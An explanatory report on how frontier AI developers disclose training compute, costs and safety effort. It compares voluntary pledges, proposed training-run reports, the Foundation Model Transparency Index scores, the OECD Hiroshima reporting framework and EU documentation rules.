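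A newer pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026, goes further on disclosure. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI among the ten companies that joined six governments in the pledge. They agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models and to give early warning of problems. BetaKit's summary mentions no promise about compute or spending.

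### The training run report

Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a much more detailed arrangement in 2023, just as three leading developers promised the British government early access to their models. They thought access alone would not give officials enough warning, so they suggested a voluntary pilot in which companies would also report on each major training run. They developed the proposal through interviews with policy researchers, British officials and staff at frontier companies.

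Half of the report would cover compute, including the total in FLOP, GPU-hours, chips, location and provider. DeepSeek's published account of V3 contains several of these entries, so a developer could produce everything the report would include. Much of the information also exists before a training run begins, because companies have to plan and budget for compute.

The other half would cover what the model can do. Companies would describe its intended uses and list every evaluation they had run, including tests for dangerous abilities such as designing weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. They would also say who ran the tests and how large the effort was. Reporting the size of the effort comes closer to disclosing priorities than anything in the three pledges, because it would show officials whether a company had put serious work into testing.

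A company would complete the report in stages. Before training, it could supply the planned compute and intended uses of the model. It would add to the report periodically during the run, complete the test results, ideally at least a month before release, and update them afterwards. Officials could compare the versions and ask why, for example, a run had used twice the planned compute. The scheme would apply only to models above a threshold of compute or general ability, which Mulani and Whittlestone left for others to set.

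The proposal called for a team of three to handle the reports and turn them into advice for regulators, standards bodies and security agencies. The team would have a policy manager and two technical experts, whom the government might borrow from outside organisations. Three people could probably read reports on a small number of large training runs, but they would have little time to investigate a doubtful figure.

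Besides limiting who could read the full reports, the secrecy rules would have the government and the companies agree on a protocol for every transfer of information. It would be similar to cybersecurity's Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colours to show how widely a recipient may share something. Later, the software holding the reports could enforce these limits. Mulani and Whittlestone also wanted companies to report to a single body, because they feared that compulsory or duplicate requests would make companies share less information, and do so less carefully.

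They also worried that the scheme might discourage testing, because a company that must report the results of every dangerous-capability test can avoid reporting bad news by running fewer tests. To address this, they suggested assurances about how the government could use the information, and possibly some protection from legal liability. But a government that promises not to act on a worrying result gives up part of the reason for collecting it, and liability protection could leave people harmed by a model with less recourse against a company that knew of the danger.

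This problem is much smaller for the compute half of the report. A company can choose not to find out whether its model helps with weapons, but it cannot train the model without using compute, and it has commercial reasons to track how much it uses. If a government had to start with only one half, it would find it easier to get honest reports about compute, though they would reveal less about danger.

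### Belfield's list of what to share before training

Belfield asks what the Seoul companies could disclose before a training run starts, and to whom. Six of the eight items he lists concern compute or help outsiders interpret it.

- **Start and end dates:** Government testers could reserve staff, and schools and job centres could prepare for a new model. Publication would also help rivals guess the release date and change their own plans.
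- **Expected compute in FLOP:** Governments would know whether the run would cross a legal threshold, and the public could estimate its energy use. Rivals could estimate its cost.
- **The training data:** The size of the dataset helps to check the compute figure, and a description could reveal, for instance, whether it contains biological sequences. Companies often treat their data as a commercial secret, and some may fear copyright lawsuits.
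- **Expected capability:** A company would say how capable it expects the model to be and whether the model may approach one of the company's own risk thresholds. This too could help competitors.
- **The computing cluster:** This covers its location, owner, main energy source and total capacity. Details that would help an attacker should go only to governments or other trusted bodies.
- **The testers:** A company would name the internal and external groups that will evaluate the model, with their resources and the weeks or months they will have. Belfield sees little reason to keep this secret, since companies already publish such information after training.

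The other two items are how a company will monitor the model during training and how it will protect it. Security is the clearest example of a divided disclosure. The company could tell the public whether it considers its protection sufficient, and give the government full details of its physical security, staff vetting and cyber defences.

Belfield sets out the benefits of publishing dates, FLOP, data and expected capability, and the commercial objections to each, then says that companies must weigh them, without deciding for them. This follows the Seoul clause, but it leaves a company that prefers secrecy as free to withhold the information as it was before. He is firmer about the objection that reporting would be a burden, arguing that the paperwork would cost very little next to a frontier training run and that companies already hold the information.

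He also doubts that companies can keep the location of large runs secret for long. He thinks a cluster that draws a gigawatt is economical only for frontier training, and satellite images can show its gas turbines or its connection to a power plant. The point about satellite images is stronger than the point about economics. Images can reveal the site and its power supply, but not whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions.

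### Checking the figures against one another

The items are worth more together because each can expose an error in the others. Dates and cluster capacity set an upper limit on compute, by the same hardware formula that applies to V3. Take an invented case in which a company plans to use 50,000 H100 chips for 100 days:

50,000 × (100 × 86,400) × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is the most the chips could do at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent utilisation they would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. They could not reach a forecast of 10^27 even at their faster 8-bit speed. A forecast of 2 × 10^25 would imply utilisation below 5 per cent, and an official could reasonably ask how the remaining capacity would be used.

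The explanation may be innocent, since a company can use part of a cluster for one run and the rest for other work, as DeepSeek may have done with V3. Belfield's list includes the cluster's total capacity but not the number of chips assigned to the run. Mulani and Whittlestone's report includes that number and the GPU-hours, so a government that combined the two designs could check a company's figures much more closely.

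Belfield also proposes a comparison based on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's performance to its compute, size and training data. For a given amount of compute, they imply a best combination of model size and data. If a company announced an enormous run with a small dataset, the mismatch would prompt questions. This check is looser than the hardware-based one because developers often depart from the best combination deliberately, for instance by training a small model on far more data so that it costs less to run.

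Expected capability is even harder to check. An accurate forecast of a model's loss, like OpenAI's for GPT-4, does not directly show whether the model can help plan a cyberattack. Belfield accepts that surprises can happen during training, so he wants companies to explain how they will watch for them.

All these comparisons test whether a company's statements are consistent with each other. A company that understated its chips, training time and FLOP together could pass them. To catch that, a government would need evidence from someone else, such as the cloud provider or the electricity supplier.

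*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that Belfield helped to write, proposed "high-precision compute measurement", in which one or more AI laboratories would measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail, then report on whether others could use the same methods. Such a measurement would also have required the laboratories to decide how to treat failed experiments and discarded versions, years before the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission wrote their rules.

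### From compulsory reports to access for testers

The United States briefly made some of this reporting compulsory. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government their training plans, how they protected the models and what their red-teaming had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The order did not require companies to make this information public.

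In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out more detailed reporting requirements. Belfield quotes the bureau's reason for asking about cybersecurity, which was that the government might come to depend on these models and could not safely do so without knowing whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Because reporting would be mandatory, a company with something to hide could not decline, as it could under either voluntary design.

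President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023. But those commitments never covered the planned training runs and cluster capacity that the order had required companies to report, and no later White House pledge has covered them.

Most of what developers now voluntarily give governments is access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that let its staff assess the models' risks directly. In June 2026 Trump ordered another voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests some models before release by arrangement with their developers.

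Mulani and Whittlestone warned in 2023 that access to models could not replace a training run report. Officials who test a finished model can learn what it does, including things its developer missed, but they cannot work out from its answers how much compute went into it. By the time they have a model to test, the company has already used most of that compute.

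## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Governments have mostly settled for access to finished models, but a group of academics has publicly asked developers for compute and cost figures since 2023. In their Foundation Model Transparency Index, they score each company out of 100 on what it discloses about its flagship foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, released in December 2025. That edition still appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) presented its results as current in October 2026.

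Of the 13 companies in that edition, only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute they had used to train their models or what the models had cost. Neither company's model is among those thought to have used the most compute.

### From questionnaire to score

A company scores either one point or zero on each of the 100 indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

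The standard for earning a point can be quite low. *IBM* (2024), one of the company reports that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes for the index, includes the rule for training data size, which required companies to give the size in suitable units, such as tokens, to one significant figure. IBM answered "2.5 trillion tokens" and got the point, but "about 3 trillion" would have been precise enough.

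For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on all 100 indicators within four weeks, with up to two more weeks on request. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company declined because, it said, this type of transparency did not suit business-to-business companies, but the three highest scorers all sell to other businesses.

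The team itself prepared reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Team members searched the companies' websites, technical reports and regulatory filings, and had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search the same kinds of sources. The agent was good at finding scattered downstream information, such as usage policies. On upstream indicators, it missed information that people had found for nearly three indicators per company, and found information they had missed for only one indicator per two companies. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream information is usually in a few long documents that someone has to read closely.

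Two researchers then scored each answer. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company had a week to make an initial response, and many later argued their case in emails and meetings. Companies could also add information. On average they changed or clarified their answers on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

### The questions on compute, money and plans

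Twelve of the 2025 indicators concern the resources behind a model or the company's plans:

- the compute used for the final training run
- the compute used to build the model, including experiments
- the time the final run took
- the type and amount of hardware
- the compute provider
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- internal compute allocation
- the cost of the model
- an organisation chart of the employees who develop and release it
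- a roadmap of upcoming models, features or products

The first nine indicators make up the index's compute category. Separate indicators for the final training run and for total compute avoid some of the trouble over counting rules, because a company that answers both shows how much compute its experiments add. The team asks about teacher models under a different indicator, which covers the other models that the new one derives from.

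Wan and colleagues define each indicator with a one-line question, and a separate online specification sets out what an answer must contain. The question for compute allocation is "How is compute allocated across the teams building and working to release the model?" and the question for cost is "What is the cost of building the model?"

Both questions are about a single model. A full answer to the first could reveal that a safety team received a tenth of the compute used by the teams behind that model, which is more than any of the pledges to governments would reveal. It would leave out the compute the company uses to serve users and for unrelated research. The cost question likewise does not cover a company's total spending.

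### Who disclosed what in 2025

| Company and model | Score out of 100 | Compute points out of 9 | Compute information that earned points | Model cost | Organisation chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 9 | All nine indicators | Yes | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 9 | All nine indicators | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 2 | Hardware, provider | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 0 | None | No | No |
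| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 1 | Provider | No | No |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 1 | Provider | No | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 0 | None | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 4 | Training time, hardware, provider, compute allocation | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 2 | Provider, carbon emissions | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 1 | Provider | No | No |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | None | No | No |
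| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | None | No | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 1 | Provider | No | No |

One passage in the paper lists scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the scores in the table produce the published average of 40.69.

Nine companies named their compute provider, and seven of those said they used their own machines. No more than four companies met any other compute indicator. Four described their hardware well enough to earn the point. Three disclosed training time, three disclosed carbon emissions, and three disclosed compute allocation. Only IBM and Writer earned the points for training compute, total compute, energy and water.

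Companies were much more willing to disclose their plans than their past spending. Nine published a roadmap. A roadmap can help a company attract investors and customers, and listing planned products does not commit it to a budget.

DeepSeek probably earned its point for compute allocation by publishing a breakdown of GPU-hours by training stage. The breakdown covers the training of particular models, not the company's whole stock of chips.

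DeepSeek also shows a weakness in counting only figures that a company states outright. It got no point for training compute, though anyone can calculate V3's from the active parameters and training tokens that DeepSeek published. Meta is a similar case. It reported a cumulative 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100 chips for its Llama 4 models. With the hardware formula and utilisation of between 33 and 50 per cent, that comes to

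(7.38 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × (0.33 to 0.5) ≈ 0.9 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

for the models together. It is a rough estimate, but there is no comparable way to produce one for Claude 4 or o3 from what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, since neither earned a single compute point.

Wan and colleagues list Meta's answer on hardware as a partial step backwards, because Meta reported using 16,000 A100 chips in 2024 but in 2025 gave the type of chip and not the number. However, GPU-hours are more useful than a chip count for estimating compute, because 16,000 chips could have run for a week or a year.

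### What IBM published

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, 28 of the 30 model points and 33 of the 36 downstream points. It was the only company to name its sources of licensed data, to release code that lets others train and run the model, and to publish tests of the model's risks that outsiders could repeat. The two model points it missed, which no company earned, were for measuring how far the training data overlapped with the evaluation tests and for letting outsiders repeat the tests of the model's safety measures.

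Some of the answers behind this score are short. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM's answer on which of several methods it used to acquire data is one sentence listing four: existing public datasets, web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data.

The most informative answer for this subject was on cost. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model, which has about 8 billion parameters, cost $10 million:

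- $4 million for processing data
- $2 million for finding good training settings
- $2 million for the final pre-training run
- $2 million for post-training and the experiments that went with it

If IBM had counted only the final pre-training run, it could have advertised a $2 million model. Its disclosure is a rare real example of the gap between the cost of the final run and the full cost of developing a model, which was the issue in the argument over DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. But multiplying DeepSeek's figure by five on this basis would be a mistake, because the proportions may be very different for a model many times larger.

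Writer put its cost at $7–8 million, including $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues treat the $6 million as the cost of the final training run, which would then account for about 80 per cent of the total, compared with 20 per cent for IBM. They conclude that the two companies spend their money very differently. The companies may instead have put similar work under different headings. Writer lists no cost for data, and it is hard to believe that preparing the data cost nothing.

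The team accepted both answers, so an approximate total with a rough breakdown evidently earns the point. Google told the team that disclosing total costs would risk compromising highly confidential business information. IBM and Writer apparently found that risk acceptable, though a company spending hundreds of times as much on a model might reasonably disagree.

### How the 2024 edition obtained new figures

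The team has changed its method in every edition, first by asking companies for reports and then by rewriting the questions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | The original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.69 | 95 |

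The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies on public information, and the companies could then contest their scores. Meta scored highest, for Llama 2, and Amazon scored lowest, with 12 points. All ten were opaque about the cost of their computing.

For the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues asked 19 companies to write the reports themselves, and 14 did so. A company could now earn points for information first published in its report, and each report recorded whether an answer was new. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, these disclosures accounted for about half their points.

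Compute was one of the three areas with the most new information. Several companies disclosed the FLOP and hardware used for their flagship models for the first time. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, said it had used 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP, 768 Nvidia A100 chips, 2,048 of Google's TPUs and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. It also put its carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes, a range too wide to be very informative.

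This is good evidence that some developers had kept quiet because nobody had asked them in a form they could easily answer, not because they were determined to keep the figures secret. They had no particular reason to publish the figures until they received a questionnaire that would give them a public score.

The effect did not last at AI21. In 2025, reporting on a newer model, the company gave no figure for compute, energy or emissions. It said it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 per cent from Nvidia and 40 per cent from Google, whereas it had previously given exact numbers of chips. It referred to its compute providers' sustainability programmes for environmental effects. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens the year before.

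AI21's earlier answers show how much a rival can learn by combining such numbers. If the 2024 model used all its parameters for every token and saw the data once, the short formula gives its size:

P ≈ (6 × 10^23) / (6 × 1.2 × 10^12) ≈ 83 billion parameters

Google cited this kind of inference as a reason for withholding its FLOP figures in 2025. AI21 gave no such reason, so there is no way to tell whether it had become more worried about competitors or no longer thought the figures were worth the effort of disclosing.

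In 2025, OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, a less sensitive detail that it had disclosed in 2024 as Microsoft Azure. Mistral's upstream score fell from 15 points to zero after it switched from an open-weight flagship model to a closed one.

### How much transparency fell

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the team scored a different set of companies, although Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported the fall as a decline in disclosure across the industry. The paper's abstract gives the 2025 average as 40, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives it as 41.

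The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49. This drop of five or six points is only about a third of the headline decline. The rest arose because five companies that had averaged more than 60 were replaced by Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5.

Even the smaller drop is hard to interpret, because only nine indicators stayed the same. The team made several others stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to improve. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped preparing their own reports and left that to the team.

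Some of the nine companies' scores rose sharply and others fell sharply, which the average does not show. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to choices made by individual companies. That seems right, because a general climate of secrecy would not explain why the gap between IBM and Meta grew from four points in 2024 to 64 a year later.

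The best evidence of a decline is therefore the specific facts that companies used to publish and no longer do, such as AI21's compute total and OpenAI's provider. The fall in participation is also evidence. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, and 30 per cent in 2025.

### What a point is worth

Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, compared with 25 for companies whose reports the index team prepared. One explanation is that companies preparing their own reports disclose information that outsiders could not find. For 59 per cent of the upstream indicators, only these companies earned a point.

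Another explanation is that open companies are more likely to volunteer. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable model weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The volunteers were more open to begin with, but this gap is much narrower than the gap in total scores, so the work of answering probably matters a great deal too. AI21 gained 19 of its 66 points during the response period.

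A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it did not spend much time on the index. This ambiguity matters less for compute than for scattered information about usage policies, because a FLOP total is easy to recognise in a technical report. If Anthropic had published a FLOP total for Claude 4, the team would very likely have found it.

The team also gives some points to companies that publish no figure. Since 2025, a developer can earn a point by saying it lacks the information and naming the outside party that has it. For example, a company that rents its chips might depend on its cloud provider for energy data. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally gives the point as long as the company is clear about the restriction. This is fair to small developers, but a company can earn a point for energy without publishing a figure. Writer earned every point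 in the usage data category, even though no company in the index gave detailed statistics on use of its flagship model.

The team does not verify the numbers that companies publish. IBM's compute total is easier to trust than most because IBM also disclosed the model's size, the amount of data, the hardware and the training time, so outsiders could check the total by both methods of calculation. They could not check IBM's $10 million figure as fully. They could estimate the cost of the final run from chip-hours and a rental price, but they would have to trust IBM's figure of $4 million for data processing.

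Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these and say they did not affect the scores. Readers can check IBM's published answers against the criteria, so favouritism would be hard to hide.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in compute and spending is that the index weights every indicator equally. A company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for disclosing its training compute. Anthropic came fourth overall with no points on compute, cost or organisation. DeepSeek came eighth, although it disclosed far more about how it trained its model.

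## The OECD reporting framework for the G7 code of conduct

The OECD also asks developers a standard list of questions as part of its reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct. It does not score the answers or check whether they are true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice. The OECD has never asked them for their training compute, energy use, research budget or the share of research spending that goes to safety.

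### How the scheme works

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in May 2023. The HAIP code of conduct encourages developers to take 11 actions, including identifying risks, reporting publicly and helping to write technical standards. In March 2024, G7 ministers decided to monitor how companies applied the code, and the OECD designed a questionnaire to do it (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out a draft that summer (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*). The OECD launched the final version in February 2025 and invited the first reports by 15 April. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, by researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, evaluates the first year of reporting.

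Under the rules in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an organisation must answer every question, confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has left no question blank and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. Organisations that complete the process appear on a public list, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

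The OECD can remove an organisation from the list for missing the yearly update, giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that does not match its report. The last ground would be a stronger threat if organisations' answers were specific enough to disprove.

Participants must also leave out confidential and proprietary information. The OECD's draft questionnaire, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), explained that this was because the code is voluntary and information about model development can be sensitive. A company that treats its compute total as a secret therefore follows the rules by omitting it. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish, so it could in principle collect compute figures confidentially.

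### The questions closest to spending

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Most of them are about risk assessment, security, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content. Five come close to spending and priorities:

- how the organisation advances "research and investment" in safety, security, fairness and related subjects
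- how it works on and invests in research on identifying AI-generated content
- whether it takes part in projects and investments that support AI safety
- what research or investment it is pursuing to reduce socio-economic or environmental risks
- what research or investment it is pursuing to increase the socio-economic and environmental benefits of AI

An organisation can answer all five questions without giving any numbers. The environmental question is about research into environmental risks, so an organisation can answer it without saying how much electricity it uses. In the transparency section, the OECD asks which kinds of information an organisation's public documents contain. It lists safety evaluations, red-teaming results, capabilities and limitations, but not model size or training compute.

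Leaving out training compute is easier to defend than leaving out spending. A FLOP total belongs to a particular model, and many of the reporting organisations do not train large models. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 described the organisation as a whole, ten mixed company policy with details of specific models, and only one was mainly about models. A safety budget, however, belongs to a company, and the OECD set out to document company practice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers how a developer divides compute among the teams behind one model, and the OECD could have asked how the developer divides all its compute.

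### What OpenAI, Anthropic and NTT answered

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI used the phrase "invest heavily" in its answer on safety research but gave no amount. It described the kinds of research it does, such as red-teaming and work on understanding what happens inside models, and mentioned grants, fellowships and partnerships with universities.

For the questions on identifying AI content and on safety projects, OpenAI referred readers to an earlier answer, which mentions a $2 million fund that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to support AI education and understanding. OpenAI did not say how much of the money was its own. Because the fund pays for education, its size does not show what either company spends on making models safe.

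On socio-economic and environmental risks, OpenAI wrote about its economic research and its new chief economist but did not mention energy or emissions. Its most informative number about effort is in the section on testing, where it reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on GPT-4o before launch, some with access for several months. That gives a rough idea of the scale of the testing, but not of the hours or cost.

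Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has no figures on any of the five questions. Anthropic answered each one by naming sections of its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it describes its safety practices and voluntary commitments. Bogen and colleagues count ten pages in Anthropic's report, compared with 30 in OpenAI's and 60 in Microsoft's.

Linking to a website instead of answering in the report undermines the purpose of a standard questionnaire, which is to let people compare answers between companies and from year to year. If Anthropic rewrites the page it links to, its 2025 report will point to the new text. Links do save companies from writing the same thing twice, and a page that is kept up to date may well serve readers better than a yearly form. About a third of the 24 organisations used links extensively, and Bogen and colleagues recommended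 that companies put the information in the report itself, even if they have to copy and paste it.

The Japanese telecommunications group NTT (2025) assesses AI projects with a group-wide checklist and classifies their risk as unacceptable (and therefore prohibited), high or limited. This could help customers understand how NTT decides which uses to allow, but it does not show how much money or staff the group puts into managing risks. Bogen and colleagues found that telecommunications operators generally fitted AI into their existing risk management procedures and said little about the dangers of frontier models.

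The reports generally lacked numbers. Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others, though they could have given the most, and relied on documents they had already published.

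In September 2025 the OECD (2025) announced, based on developers' own reports, that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure".

### Why companies took part, and what they found difficult

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies and four American ones. Their account on the OECD's website, also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, sorts the companies' motives by the audience they had in mind:

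- **International bodies:** Companies wanted to be visible in discussions of AI governance and to show that they followed international norms.
- **Governments and regulators:** They hoped to gain trust and to influence future rules.
- **Business customers and partners:** A report could make clear who was responsible for which risks.
- **The public:** Companies wanted a reputation for ethical behaviour, including among students looking for jobs.
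- **Their own employees:** Writing the report made departments agree on terms and responsibilities.

Many of the companies said that this internal work was as valuable as the published report. This benefit is plausible and does not depend on outsiders reading the answers, which helps explain why companies volunteered for a scheme with so few readers. About half the respondents to a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

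These motives give companies little reason to add resource figures that nobody has requested. A business customer choosing a supplier wants to know about data protection and responsibility for errors, and a FLOP total would help little with either. Governments are the most likely to want compute and spending figures, but a company that hopes to influence regulation has an interest in choosing which facts the regulator sees.

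The main difficulty participants described was deciding how much to write. Some did not know whether to report on particular models or on company policy, or whether to answer as a developer or as a user of other companies' AI. The framework's vagueness also allowed very different organisations to take part.

Small companies often lacked the staff and policy knowledge to work through the questions, and the ones that build on other companies' models could not easily answer those about training data or research investment. TELUS Digital, which does not deploy advanced AI systems, marked several sections as not applicable.

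At a meeting in June 2025, the Tokyo researchers also presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants strongly objected because they thought simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those best at presenting themselves. The companies being scored would have an interest in opposing the system, but participation in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell after 2024, which gives the objection some support.

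### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched a new version of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized companies. An organisation now states whether it develops models, builds applications or uses AI systems, and the OECD marks which questions suit each role. Tick-boxes replace much of the free text.

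The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions instead of 39, but many of them have several follow-up questions, so the form is longer than the number suggests. For a frontier developer, it covers several subjects in more detail than before:

- the thresholds at which the company considers a severe risk unreasonable unless it takes measures to reduce it
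- who has the authority to release a model, and what evidence that person or group needs
- how the company restricts, monitors and interrupts AI agents, which are systems that act with some autonomy, and how it assesses the risks when several agents interact
- whether national AI safety institutes take part in its testing
- whether it publishes statistics on how people use its AI

A full answer on release decisions would be useful evidence about a company's priorities. It could show, for example, whether a safety team can stop a launch or only advise against it. Tick-boxes make companies easier to compare, because the OECD can count how many use a particular safeguard.

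Tick-boxes work badly for research and investment. The OECD now asks developers to tick the areas in which they advance research and investment, and a developer can tick "Safety" however little it does. Developers then describe their main initiatives, and the OECD suggests examples such as dedicated safety teams and funding for research programmes. They could include headcounts or budgets, but the OECD does not ask for them.

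An organisation can tick a box to show that it pursues research or investment related to environmental matters such as energy use and computational efficiency, but it does not have to report how much energy it uses.

The OECD now asks for one amount, an optional estimate of the staff time and annual expenses that an organisation puts into "compliance activities". This could help the OECD find out whether reporting is too expensive for small companies. It would be a poor measure of how seriously a company takes safety, since a high figure might only mean that the company operates in many countries and has many forms to fill in.

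In version 2.0, the OECD asks frontier developers for more information about how they control their systems, but almost nothing new about resources. Bogen and colleagues had recommended separate guidance for different roles, a mix of structured and open questions, and more quantitative measurements. The OECD adopted the first two. For the third, it added a "metrics" field throughout the form, where organisations name the metrics they use but do not have to give the results.

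### Who has reported

The first round, in April 2025, brought in 19 reports. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now lists 25 for that round. The OECD's 2025 study, published in September, covered only 20 of them, although the OECD says it analysed all 25. The other five, from Hitachi, Amazon, the AI company ABEJA, the Danish company Milestone and India's Infosys, were submitted between October and December.

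The OECD's list of submissions had another 35 reports for 2026 by the end of November.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
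| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

All of the net growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0. The French participants include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and the freelancing platform Malt. The OECD hoped to attract organisations like these, but they have little training compute to disclose. Fayston Preparatory School, a secondary school in Korea, has reported in both years.

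Among companies that build large models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google reported in both years, and Cohere joined in 2026. Meta, xAI, Apple, Nvidia and IBM appear in neither year, although IBM scored highest in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. No organisation from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, is on the list.

No Chinese developers take part either, though they may not be eligible. Participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is not an OECD member, so its companies would have to qualify by one of the other routes.

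Pledges to report have not reliably predicted who would report. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it said more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, and it named most of them. Six months later, only about 20 had a 2026 report on the list. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those without one. Anthropic had reported, although it was not among the named pledgers.

Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, had gone more than a year without a new report by the end of November. The OECD's rules allow it to remove organisations from its public list of participants after a gap of that length.

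The OECD planned to base its next review on reports received by 1 September 2026. It does not appear to have published that review by the end of November.

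## The EU code of practice and its model documentation form

The European Union has a form for the figures that the OECD leaves out. Developers use it to state how long they trained a model, how many operations the training took, how they counted them and how much energy the training used. The completed form is for officials, who receive these figures only on request, and companies do not have to publish any of it.

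### What the law requires and what the code adds

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required any company that places general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever it is based, to keep technical documentation on them, including training compute, training time and energy use. Signing the code of practice is optional. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to three measures for meeting these documentation duties and provides a standard form they can use. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the completed form but does not require it.

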